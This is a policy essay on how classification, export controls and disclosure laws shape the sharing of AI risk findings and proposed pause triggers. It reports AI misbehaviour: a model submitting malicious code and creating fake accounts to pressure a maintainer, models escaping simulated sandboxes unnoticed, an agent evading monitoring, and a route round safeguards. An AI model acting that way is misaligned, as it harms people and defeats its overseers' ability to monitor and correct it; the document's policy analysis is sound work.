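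In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. This suggests that the government had some say over foreign access but does not show that officials kept the model from AISI. Another possible explanation is that AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one test acted against real people. It resumed most testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause cannot fully explain why AISI did not receive the model, since it tested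 OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

AISI continued to publish findings about Anthropic's models. On 23 October, AISI (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during the July incident and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared the same day and reported unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The British government and Anthropic both published even though the incident reflected badly on them.

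On 2 December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on pre-release testing. It covered an early version of Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic had given the institute access again. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI also reported a result for a model it called DERWENT, but did not disclose who had made it.

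An American official might want to classify a result about evading monitors. AISI published the score, and its use of a codename shows that it can warn people without identifying a developer. Britain also has reasons to publish that the United States lacks, since it has fewer frontier developers of its own to protect and its testing gives it influence. After AISI tested Mythos in April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

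### What secrecy protects when an ally publishes

Suppose the NSA classifies a finding that a model broke into a simulated hospital network in eight of ten attempts. A week later, AISI publishes its own test of the same model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. The United States cannot classify the British result, because the US government neither produced nor controls it. The NSA's report also stays classified, because the 2009 order does not automatically declassify information when similar information appears elsewhere. American officials would still have to refuse to confirm the NSA's finding, even though the British government had published a similar one.

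The classification would still protect whatever the NSA knew and AISI did not. If the NSA got two more successes because it had a better elicitation method, the method could be well worth hiding. The choice of targets could be too, if the simulated network copied a real one. But the finding itself would no longer be worth hiding once AISI had published it, and keeping it classified would mainly stop American agencies and cleared developers from discussing the danger openly. The sensible response to a publication like AISI's is to review the American report that week and release at least an unclassified extract.

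Joint tests are harder because AISI could not publish without American consent if it used American questions or read the NSA's report. A British civil servant who made a damaging disclosure of information another state had shared in confidence could be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act 1989. The United States also restricts British results that it receives in confidence. They count as foreign government information, and the 2009 order presumes that leaking them would damage national security. If American officials often classified joint results, AISI would have a good reason to test alone, and both countries would lose a check on their own mistakes.

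### Reporting duties in the European Union

A developer that sells a powerful model in the EU must give the European Commission information about it, whatever the American government has shared. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangers, keep records of the tests and supply them on request. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A capability finding alone is not a serious incident, because the Act defines serious incidents by the harm they cause, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

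Findings reach the Commission mainly through the code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the European market, including test results for cyberattack and weapons risks. The code lets them redact information when national security laws that apply to them require it.

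The Act itself has no such exception. It does not affect member states' powers over national security, and it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither provision refers to the secrets of a country outside the EU, and a chatbot sold to the public is not used exclusively for military purposes even if the Pentagon also uses it.

| Point | Status |
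|---|---|
| The Commission can demand test records and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding them | Settled by the text of the Act |
| A developer may not give the Commission classified American information without authorisation | Settled American law |
| A signatory may redact its model report where national security law requires | Settled by the code, which is voluntary and cannot override the Act |
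| A developer may report its own test result even if the NSA has classified a similar one | Strong inference from the limits of the 2009 order, if the test was independent and the result is not Restricted Data |
| The Commission could use the Act to demand what a developer had redacted under the code | Inference |
| American secrecy law would excuse a developer from a fine | Uncertain |

American secrecy rules may not excuse a developer that withholds findings from a European regulator. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over documents did not stop an American court from ordering French companies to produce them. A European court might well treat American secrecy rules the same way, or it might reduce the developer's fine because the company had no lawful way to comply.

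In most cases the two sets of rules would not conflict. If a developer's own testers find that its model can attack hospitals, the developer can include the result in its European report even if the NSA has classified its own test. A problem arises if the developer learned of the capability only from a classified briefing. Its European report might then contain a statement that its cleared staff know is false, and the Commission can fine companies for misleading answers.

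The developer could ask the NSA for an unclassified extract, or ask it to send the finding to the Commission under the 2007 agreement. It could have uncleared testers run a broad set of network attacks, under a rule that applies to every model, and report whatever they found. It could redact the passage and tell the Commission that it had done so, unless the existence of the finding was also classified. If none of this worked, it could delay the European release. I expect most companies would choose the broad test, because it needs nobody's permission and gives the Commission a result it can check.

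A developer has fewer choices when a finding is Restricted Data. A working nuclear bomb design would be classified even if the developer's own test produced it, and the Commission has no agreement under which it could receive one. The developer could describe its safeguards and say that American government experts had tested them. Public system cards already include roughly this information.

### The June 2026 directive

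Classification controls who may see information, but in June 2026 the US government used export law to control who could use a model, which affected allies much more abruptly.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, on 9 June. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it on Friday 12 June. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 that afternoon. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

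The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model, in the United States or abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

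Both grounds looked weak for an order this broad. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter also covered people from other countries, such as a Canadian lawyer. The department had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code.

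The government could answer that access does leak technology, because a competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies. But Harvard Law Review points out that the regulations on release to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though people can reconstruct source code from them. The government's argument also doesn't fit Amazon's report, which was about people misusing Fable, not competitors copying it.

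The government disclosed very little evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the safeguards. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, gave the legal grounds but not the military uses the Commerce Department feared. Two days later, members of Congress wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the directive, and had to rely on "publicly available accounts" of his actions (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). In July, the head of the department's export control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

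The order targeted foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts 18 days offline.

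Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. Amazon had also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

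Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was small, though the security experts who signed the June open letter had reached a similar view. The company also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Readers could not check this because CAISI was no longer publishing its evaluations. Secrecy about the government's tests hurt both sides, since a published assessment could have supported the directive or shown within days that it was a mistake.

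Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the controls have ended, a court may have little left to decide. If so, the government could impose such controls again without knowing whether they are lawful.

### Two ways to restrict by nationality

Export controls suit a government that wants to act quickly against a private company. Unlike classification, an export licence requirement can apply to a company's own product, and the Commerce Department can impose one by letter without first showing how serious the damage would be. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court.

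Classification and export controls also differ in whom they restrict. A foreign citizen with a green card counts as a US person under export law and could have kept using Fable, but would not normally qualify for a clearance. Export controls let Americans share almost anything with each other, but an American without a clearance is not allowed to see a classified finding. Both systems can distinguish between allies and adversaries, classification through REL TO markings and export controls through country-by-country licences. The June directive at first treated allies and adversaries, such as Britain and Russia, the same.

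Export controls are the weaker tool for keeping a finding secret. They generally do not apply to already public information, so a developer could usually take a risk report or an elicitation method outside the regulations by posting it online for everyone, though working attack code might be treated differently. The letter itself was confidential but not classified, so Anthropic could tell the public about it the same evening.

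They may affect future releases more than they affect Fable. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, then received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June directive works as a threat against every developer. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but recommends that Congress require disclosure and allow companies to go to court. Anthropic made a similar request on 12 June, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

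Export controls can also stop an ally from making its own discoveries. Read literally, the June letter would have required a licence before AISI's British staff could use either model, even though they had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. AISI can still test a model and publish what it learns if the NSA classifies a finding, but it cannot test a model that the Commerce Department has barred foreigners from using unless it gets a licence.

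## Pause triggers that rest on secret findings

An ally that cannot test a model has to rely on whatever American officials choose to tell it. An American developer would be in a similar position if a law made it stop training because of a finding its staff were not allowed to read.

No American law works like this yet, and the triggers in a developer's own safety policy bind only that developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would come closer by pacing AI development across the industry. It would presumably allow one company's results to slow another's work.

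Such a trigger rests on four facts, and different people need to know each of them.

| Fact | Example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model breaks into a simulated hospital network without human help in at least half of its attempts | Anyone contesting the finding, and developers planning their next model |
| Result | Seven successes in ten attempts | Anyone contesting the finding |
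| Model concerned | Developer A's newest model | Its customers, and anyone who wants to repeat the test |
| Duty | Every developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must stop for 60 days and test for the same skill | The developers it binds, and anyone checking on them |

A developer can comply when it knows only what it is required to do. In June, for example, Anthropic switched off two models in response to a letter that gave little explanation.

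### One finding, three developers

In this example, Congress has enacted the duty in the table. Developer A finds the skill in a test it runs for the NSA, so an official can classify the result as information produced for the government. Developer B has a facility clearance and some cleared staff. Developer C is a start-up with no clearance, but it is training a model large enough for the rule to cover.

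If the government publishes everything, all three know at once that they must pause. C can immediately run the same tasks on its own model. A university laboratory can repeat the test and might show, for example, that the simulated network lacked defences that real hospitals have. But attackers also learn the elicitation method, and B can train its next model to do badly on those tasks.

The government could instead publish only the conclusion:

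*An AI model has crossed the cyber threshold. Developers training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations must pause for 60 days from 1 March.*

All three developers still know what to do, and attackers learn little, but the finding becomes harder to contest. A knows its own result and can argue that the testers misread it. B's cleared staff might be allowed to read the report, because a legal duty to test for the skill would give them a good case that they need to know. C can argue only that its model is too small for the rule.

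If everything is classified, the cleared people at A and B know about the pause, and C carries on training. B's executives have to stop an expensive training run without telling most of their engineers or investors why. C would be hard to punish for ignoring a duty it has never heard of. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the Los Angeles police as a felon, because she had no reason to know she had to. Similarly, if an agency fails to publish a rule that the Freedom of Information Act requires it to publish, it cannot enforce that rule against people who had no actual notice of it.

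Full classification would therefore reward developers for going without security clearances. A and B would lose two months, and C, the company officials know least about, would catch up.

Officials could avoid this by privately ordering C to stop without explaining why. An appeals court accepted a much milder version of such an order in 2006, when the programmer John Gilmore challenged a secret government directive about checking airline passengers' identification. The judges read the directive in private and upheld the policy, partly because airline staff had told Gilmore what he had to do. By this reasoning, the government can keep the text of a rule secret as long as people know what it requires of them. A court might well require more disclosure if the order shut down a company's main project for two months.

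| | Everything public | Only the conclusion public | Everything classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows they must pause? | A, B and C | A, B and C | Cleared staff at A and B |
| Who can check that others have paused? | Anyone with access to a developer's computers | Anyone with access to a developer's computers | Cleared officials and inspectors |
| Who can contest the finding? | Anyone able to repeat the test | A, and B if officials show it the details | A and possibly B, in private |

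Checking is difficult even with full publication, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has stopped a training run. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An evaluator inside C could confirm that C had obeyed a public notice, but if the notice was classified and the evaluator had no clearance, neither would know that there was anything to check.

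The ability to contest a finding matters more when one company's result binds everyone. If a test wrongly flags one harmless model in 20, and the government tests 20 harmless models in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A false alarm would delay one product under a company's own policy, but the trigger in the table would stop every large training run in the country for 60 days.

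### Secret and public thresholds

The government could publish the duty to pause but keep the threshold secret, partly because companies design around published limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips above a stated data-transfer speed. Within weeks Nvidia was offering a version of its A100 chip slowed to below the limit, and the government tightened the rule a year later. An AI developer could similarly tailor a model to stay below a published threshold if it knew the test tasks.

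Attackers might also learn from a published test. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A list of the networks used in the test might also show attackers which systems officials worry about most.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks but weaker reasons to hide the kind of skill the test measures. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that the government publish the categories of capability that lead to a review and keep the detailed test methods classified. She bases this on export control, where the government has published limits such as encryption key lengths while keeping its own assessment methods secret.

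The Nvidia case shows that published numbers also have problems. De Mooy acknowledges this for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, because developers can stay under a limit and then improve the model cheaply by other means. A trigger that names only a category of skill is harder to evade. A developer that knows only that officials test for unaided attacks on hospital networks could try to train its model to fail such tests, but the model would probably still succeed at some tasks it had never seen. If it failed at all of them, it would no longer be dangerous in that respect.

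De Mooy also argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run finishes, whether the government will review the model. This matters even more for a pause. A company that expects to reach a threshold can schedule its safety work and book less computing time. If the pause is unexpected, the company may pay for thousands of idle chips. Competition also gives developers who don't know where the threshold is a strong reason to guess high. Supporters of secrecy could argue that the uncertainty will keep developers well below the threshold, and for some it might.

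Outsiders also find more mistakes when they know the threshold. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". METR could judge this because it knew where the threshold was and had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Nobody can do the same for the NSA's classified threshold unless the government gives them access.

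The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about favouritism. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, writes that outside evaluations are meant to show the public whether a company's safety claims are sound. If officials hide the criteria, people may suspect that political connections decide which companies win approval. Londoño agrees that officials should withhold whatever would help someone launch a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

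Secret tests could still help the NSA find a danger in time for hospitals to repair their systems, so Londoño goes too far in concluding that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. His argument is stronger against a pause based on secret findings, because companies would have to give up a lot of money on the government's word. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that in August officials would not disclose even who had seen the framework. If a company escaped a pause, its competitors would have good reason to wonder why.

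Hickok points out that when the government judges the safety of drugs and vehicles, it publishes at least some of its criteria, and courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually review its records. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems. Such distrust would be a serious obstacle to any pause meant to reach beyond the United States. A developer in Paris or Beijing has no legal duty to pause in response to an American trigger, and an unexplained announcement from an American intelligence agency would probably not persuade it to do so.

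Officials could also change a secret threshold without anyone noticing. If a favoured company's model succeeded in 55% of attempts, they could raise the threshold from 50% to 60% and truthfully report that the model was below it. Companies face stricter rules on this than the NSA does. California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes a section on changes to the company's policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

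The agency could easily guard against quiet revision without publishing the threshold. On the day it adopts the threshold, it could run the classified document through a standard formula that turns any text into a short code, called a hash, and publish the code. Changing even one digit of the document would produce a different code, so once the threshold became public, anyone could check that it was the original. They could not use the code to tell whether the threshold had been sensible.

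### What redaction hides

Companies already publish their risk assessments with parts removed, and outside reviewers have sometimes seen both versions. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through acting against their developer's wishes, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

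Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same conclusion as the reviewers while placing too much confidence in the monitoring. That would be a serious mistake in a rule about pausing. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, a more capable model should prompt a reassessment, whereas good monitoring would give a developer a better case for continuing.

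This was a fairly light review of a single document. Anthropic may have removed the examples for security reasons rather than because they were unflattering, since a detailed account of how an AI agent evaded the monitoring might help someone do it again. Either way, public readers got too favourable a picture.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing. The following month, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster.

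METR's terms allowed it to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An earlier METR study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and stated that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell that they have to rely more on METR's judgement in the October assessment than in the earlier study.

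A government could copy this practice for classified findings. Anthropic had agreed in advance to let METR describe the gaps, but an official could classify the description too. A trigger law would have to guarantee that assessors could say publicly whether the decision depended on classified evidence.

### Congress, courts and whistleblowers

Members of Congress can read classified information without a clearance, although their staff need one. The two intelligence committees could therefore examine the threshold and the test results, and question the NSA's director in a closed hearing. Agencies must already keep these committees informed of intelligence activities, but testing a commercial chatbot may not count as an intelligence activity. Any trigger law should name the committees that receive each finding. De Mooy notes that a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make the Commerce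 Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.

Legislators usually can't pass on what they learn in closed sessions, but the Constitution protects what they say in the course of their work in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court held that he could not be prosecuted for it. The Senate or House can still punish a member who reveals secrets. Disclosing findings this way is at most a last resort, and agencies might tell the committees less if they feared it.

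Committees also depend on outside experts. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators at a public hearing on AI agents that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He could discuss METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in openly because METR had already published it. If the government had classified the investigation, senators could have questioned only cleared witnesses about it, in private, and other developers could not have listened.

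A developer that had to pause could go to court. Federal judges don't need clearances, and they can read classified evidence without showing it to the developer. The most useful precedent for the developer is probably *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). After President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, an appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and reply, but not to see the classified evidence.

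On that reasoning, C could insist on reading any unclassified part of the finding, but this wouldn't help if every part was classified. The judge could read the NSA's report, but C could not, so nobody would be there to explain that the simulated network was unrealistic. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on national security, and a 60-day pause might end before the court reached a decision.

A 1998 law gives employees of the NSA and its contractors a protected way to complain about secret matters. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, and the complaint can then go to the intelligence committees. An NSA tester who knew that a superior had altered a score could certainly use this route, but one who merely thought the threshold was too high might not be able to, because the law excludes differences of opinion about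 public policy.

The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), separately forbids developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from such a risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. An ordinary engineer may not be covered, and the list of recipients does not include journalists. A state law cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets, so a cleared employee of B with a complaint about a classified finding should take it to a cleared federal official. C's staff are free to talk about their own model, but they don't know about the finding.

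### State disclosure laws

California requires some AI companies to publish safety information whatever the federal government decides. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework, including how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law has no pause trigger of its own, but these companies must follow their published frameworks, so a company that promised to pause at a certain threshold and did not could face a civil penalty.

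The start-up in the example probably earns too little to be required to publish any of these summaries. It would have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, and keep the full text for five years. However, they have to give this explanation only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If the government has classified the existence of a finding, a developer may have to leave it out without showing that anything is missing.

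A developer in that position must also be careful about what it can still say, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An employee who did not know about the classified finding might qualify for that exception, but an executive who had read it probably would not.

Frontier AI developers must give California some risk information that the public cannot obtain through a records request. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A capability finding alone is not an incident, because the definition requires actual harm or a model that deceives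 its developer to escape control. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach after later amendments and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which they may redact.

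Both laws are more useful for learning what companies think of their own models than for checking the NSA, because they don't cover the federal government's tests and a state cannot compel a federal agency to release a classified threshold. But if A's independent tests showed that its model could attack hospitals, California's law would push A to publish a summary of that result when it released the model.

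### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's plan would let the government block a frontier model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as wanting a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process would rule out an unexplained letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

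The plan is less clear about whether the public would see the assessments behind those decisions. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. As Stanton describes the plan, they would also have to disclose serious incidents, and would share key sensitive information with independent evaluators, regulators or both. The plan as reported would keep the sensitive details from the public and leave open whether anyone had to publish a summary.

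Amodei writes that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public can improve society's oversight of AI companies. He also opposes using a federal law to override state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal bill should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. California's publication duties could therefore survive a federal law. But those duties begin when a company releases a model to others, so an assessment made at the start of training, when a pause would do the most good, could remain private.

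Whether officials could classify the results would depend largely on who did the testing. Amodei would allow either government agencies or government-licensed private organisations to do it. If a developer hired a licensed private tester, officials might be unable to classify the results unless the licence said the tester was working on the government's behalf. Congress could therefore make secrecy much less likely by choosing private testers, perhaps without intending to.

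The plan also includes a simpler trigger, a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model. This kind of rule works fairly well with secret findings because it binds only the company that has the model. That company knows all four facts, and an embedded evaluator can check that it waits.

### Publishing the conclusion without the details

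In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, on the advice of a biosecurity board, the American government asked both journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work.

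The editors were willing to consider it, but *Science* wanted the government to set up a way for responsible scientists to get the missing details. Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating in birds urgently needed to know which mutations to look for. Nobody could settle who would keep the full papers and decide on requests. Officials also found that export controls and freedom of information law made it hard to give the papers only to selected scientists.

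In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The biosecurity board looked at revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Its reasons included the lack of a sharing system and new information suggesting that the viruses were less dangerous than it had feared. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

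The redaction failed, but in January 2012, during the dispute, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. They later extended the pause to about a year. They could do so because everyone in the field knew what the two teams had achieved, even though most had not read the methods. This gives some reason to think that publishing only the conclusion of a finding can be enough to trigger a pause. The comparison with AI is loose, because the flu researchers were a small group who relied on public funding and were not trying to sell competing products.

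An AI trigger could start with a signed yes-or-no notice, in which a named official publicly declares whether a model has crossed the threshold and, if it has, states the duty and gives an end date. The Energy Department's 2001 notice about SILEX, the uranium enrichment process, worked similarly. C would learn that it had to stop, and the signature would show whom to blame for a mistake. The official should also publish the "no" answers, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a model without a notice had passed or the government had never tested it.

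A notice like this could stop C's training run but would not help C make its model safer. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) finds that even the papers and risk reports companies publish often lack the practical detail their rivals need, and a yes-or-no notice contains far less. C would need an unclassified extract describing the skill. It would also help if government testers ran the secret tasks on C's model and told the company only whether it had crossed the threshold. The system the biologists lacked was meant to help health officials in the same way.

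Cleared outside assessors could catch some errors. Before a notice bound anyone but A, a second team would repeat the test and publish whether it agreed, disagreed or could not tell. If each team wrongly flagged one harmless model in 20, and their errors were unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of 20 tests would fall from 64% to about 5%. The improvement would be smaller if both teams used the NSA's benchmark, since any flaw in it would affect both results, so the assessors should be free to add their own tasks.

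Assessors would also need protection from the government. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely second-guess a decision to refuse or withdraw one. An agency that disliked an assessor's answers could end the assessor's access with little explanation. Congress could make this harder by requiring the agency to tell the intelligence committees whenever it removed an assessor, and by appointing at least two organisations so that removing one would not end the outside checks.

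De Mooy's proposals for the voluntary review would also suit a pause trigger. She wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. A pause could end after 60 days unless an official justified an extension in writing. This would limit the damage from a mistaken finding that outsiders cannot challenge in time. She also asks for annual statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, because she thinks classification should not cover "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

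A fixed date for declassification would let outsiders judge the finding later. For a cyber capability, the government could publish the threshold and the score after six months, when an open-weight model might well have the same skill, and keep the elicitation method secret for longer if it was still useful to attackers. Officials could apply for an extension, but a body outside the agency should decide on it, or the agency could keep delaying publication. Publication would come too late to save C from a mistaken pause, but it would show whether the NSA had applied the threshold it adopted. Officials might also test more carefully if they knew A's engineers would see the score within the year.
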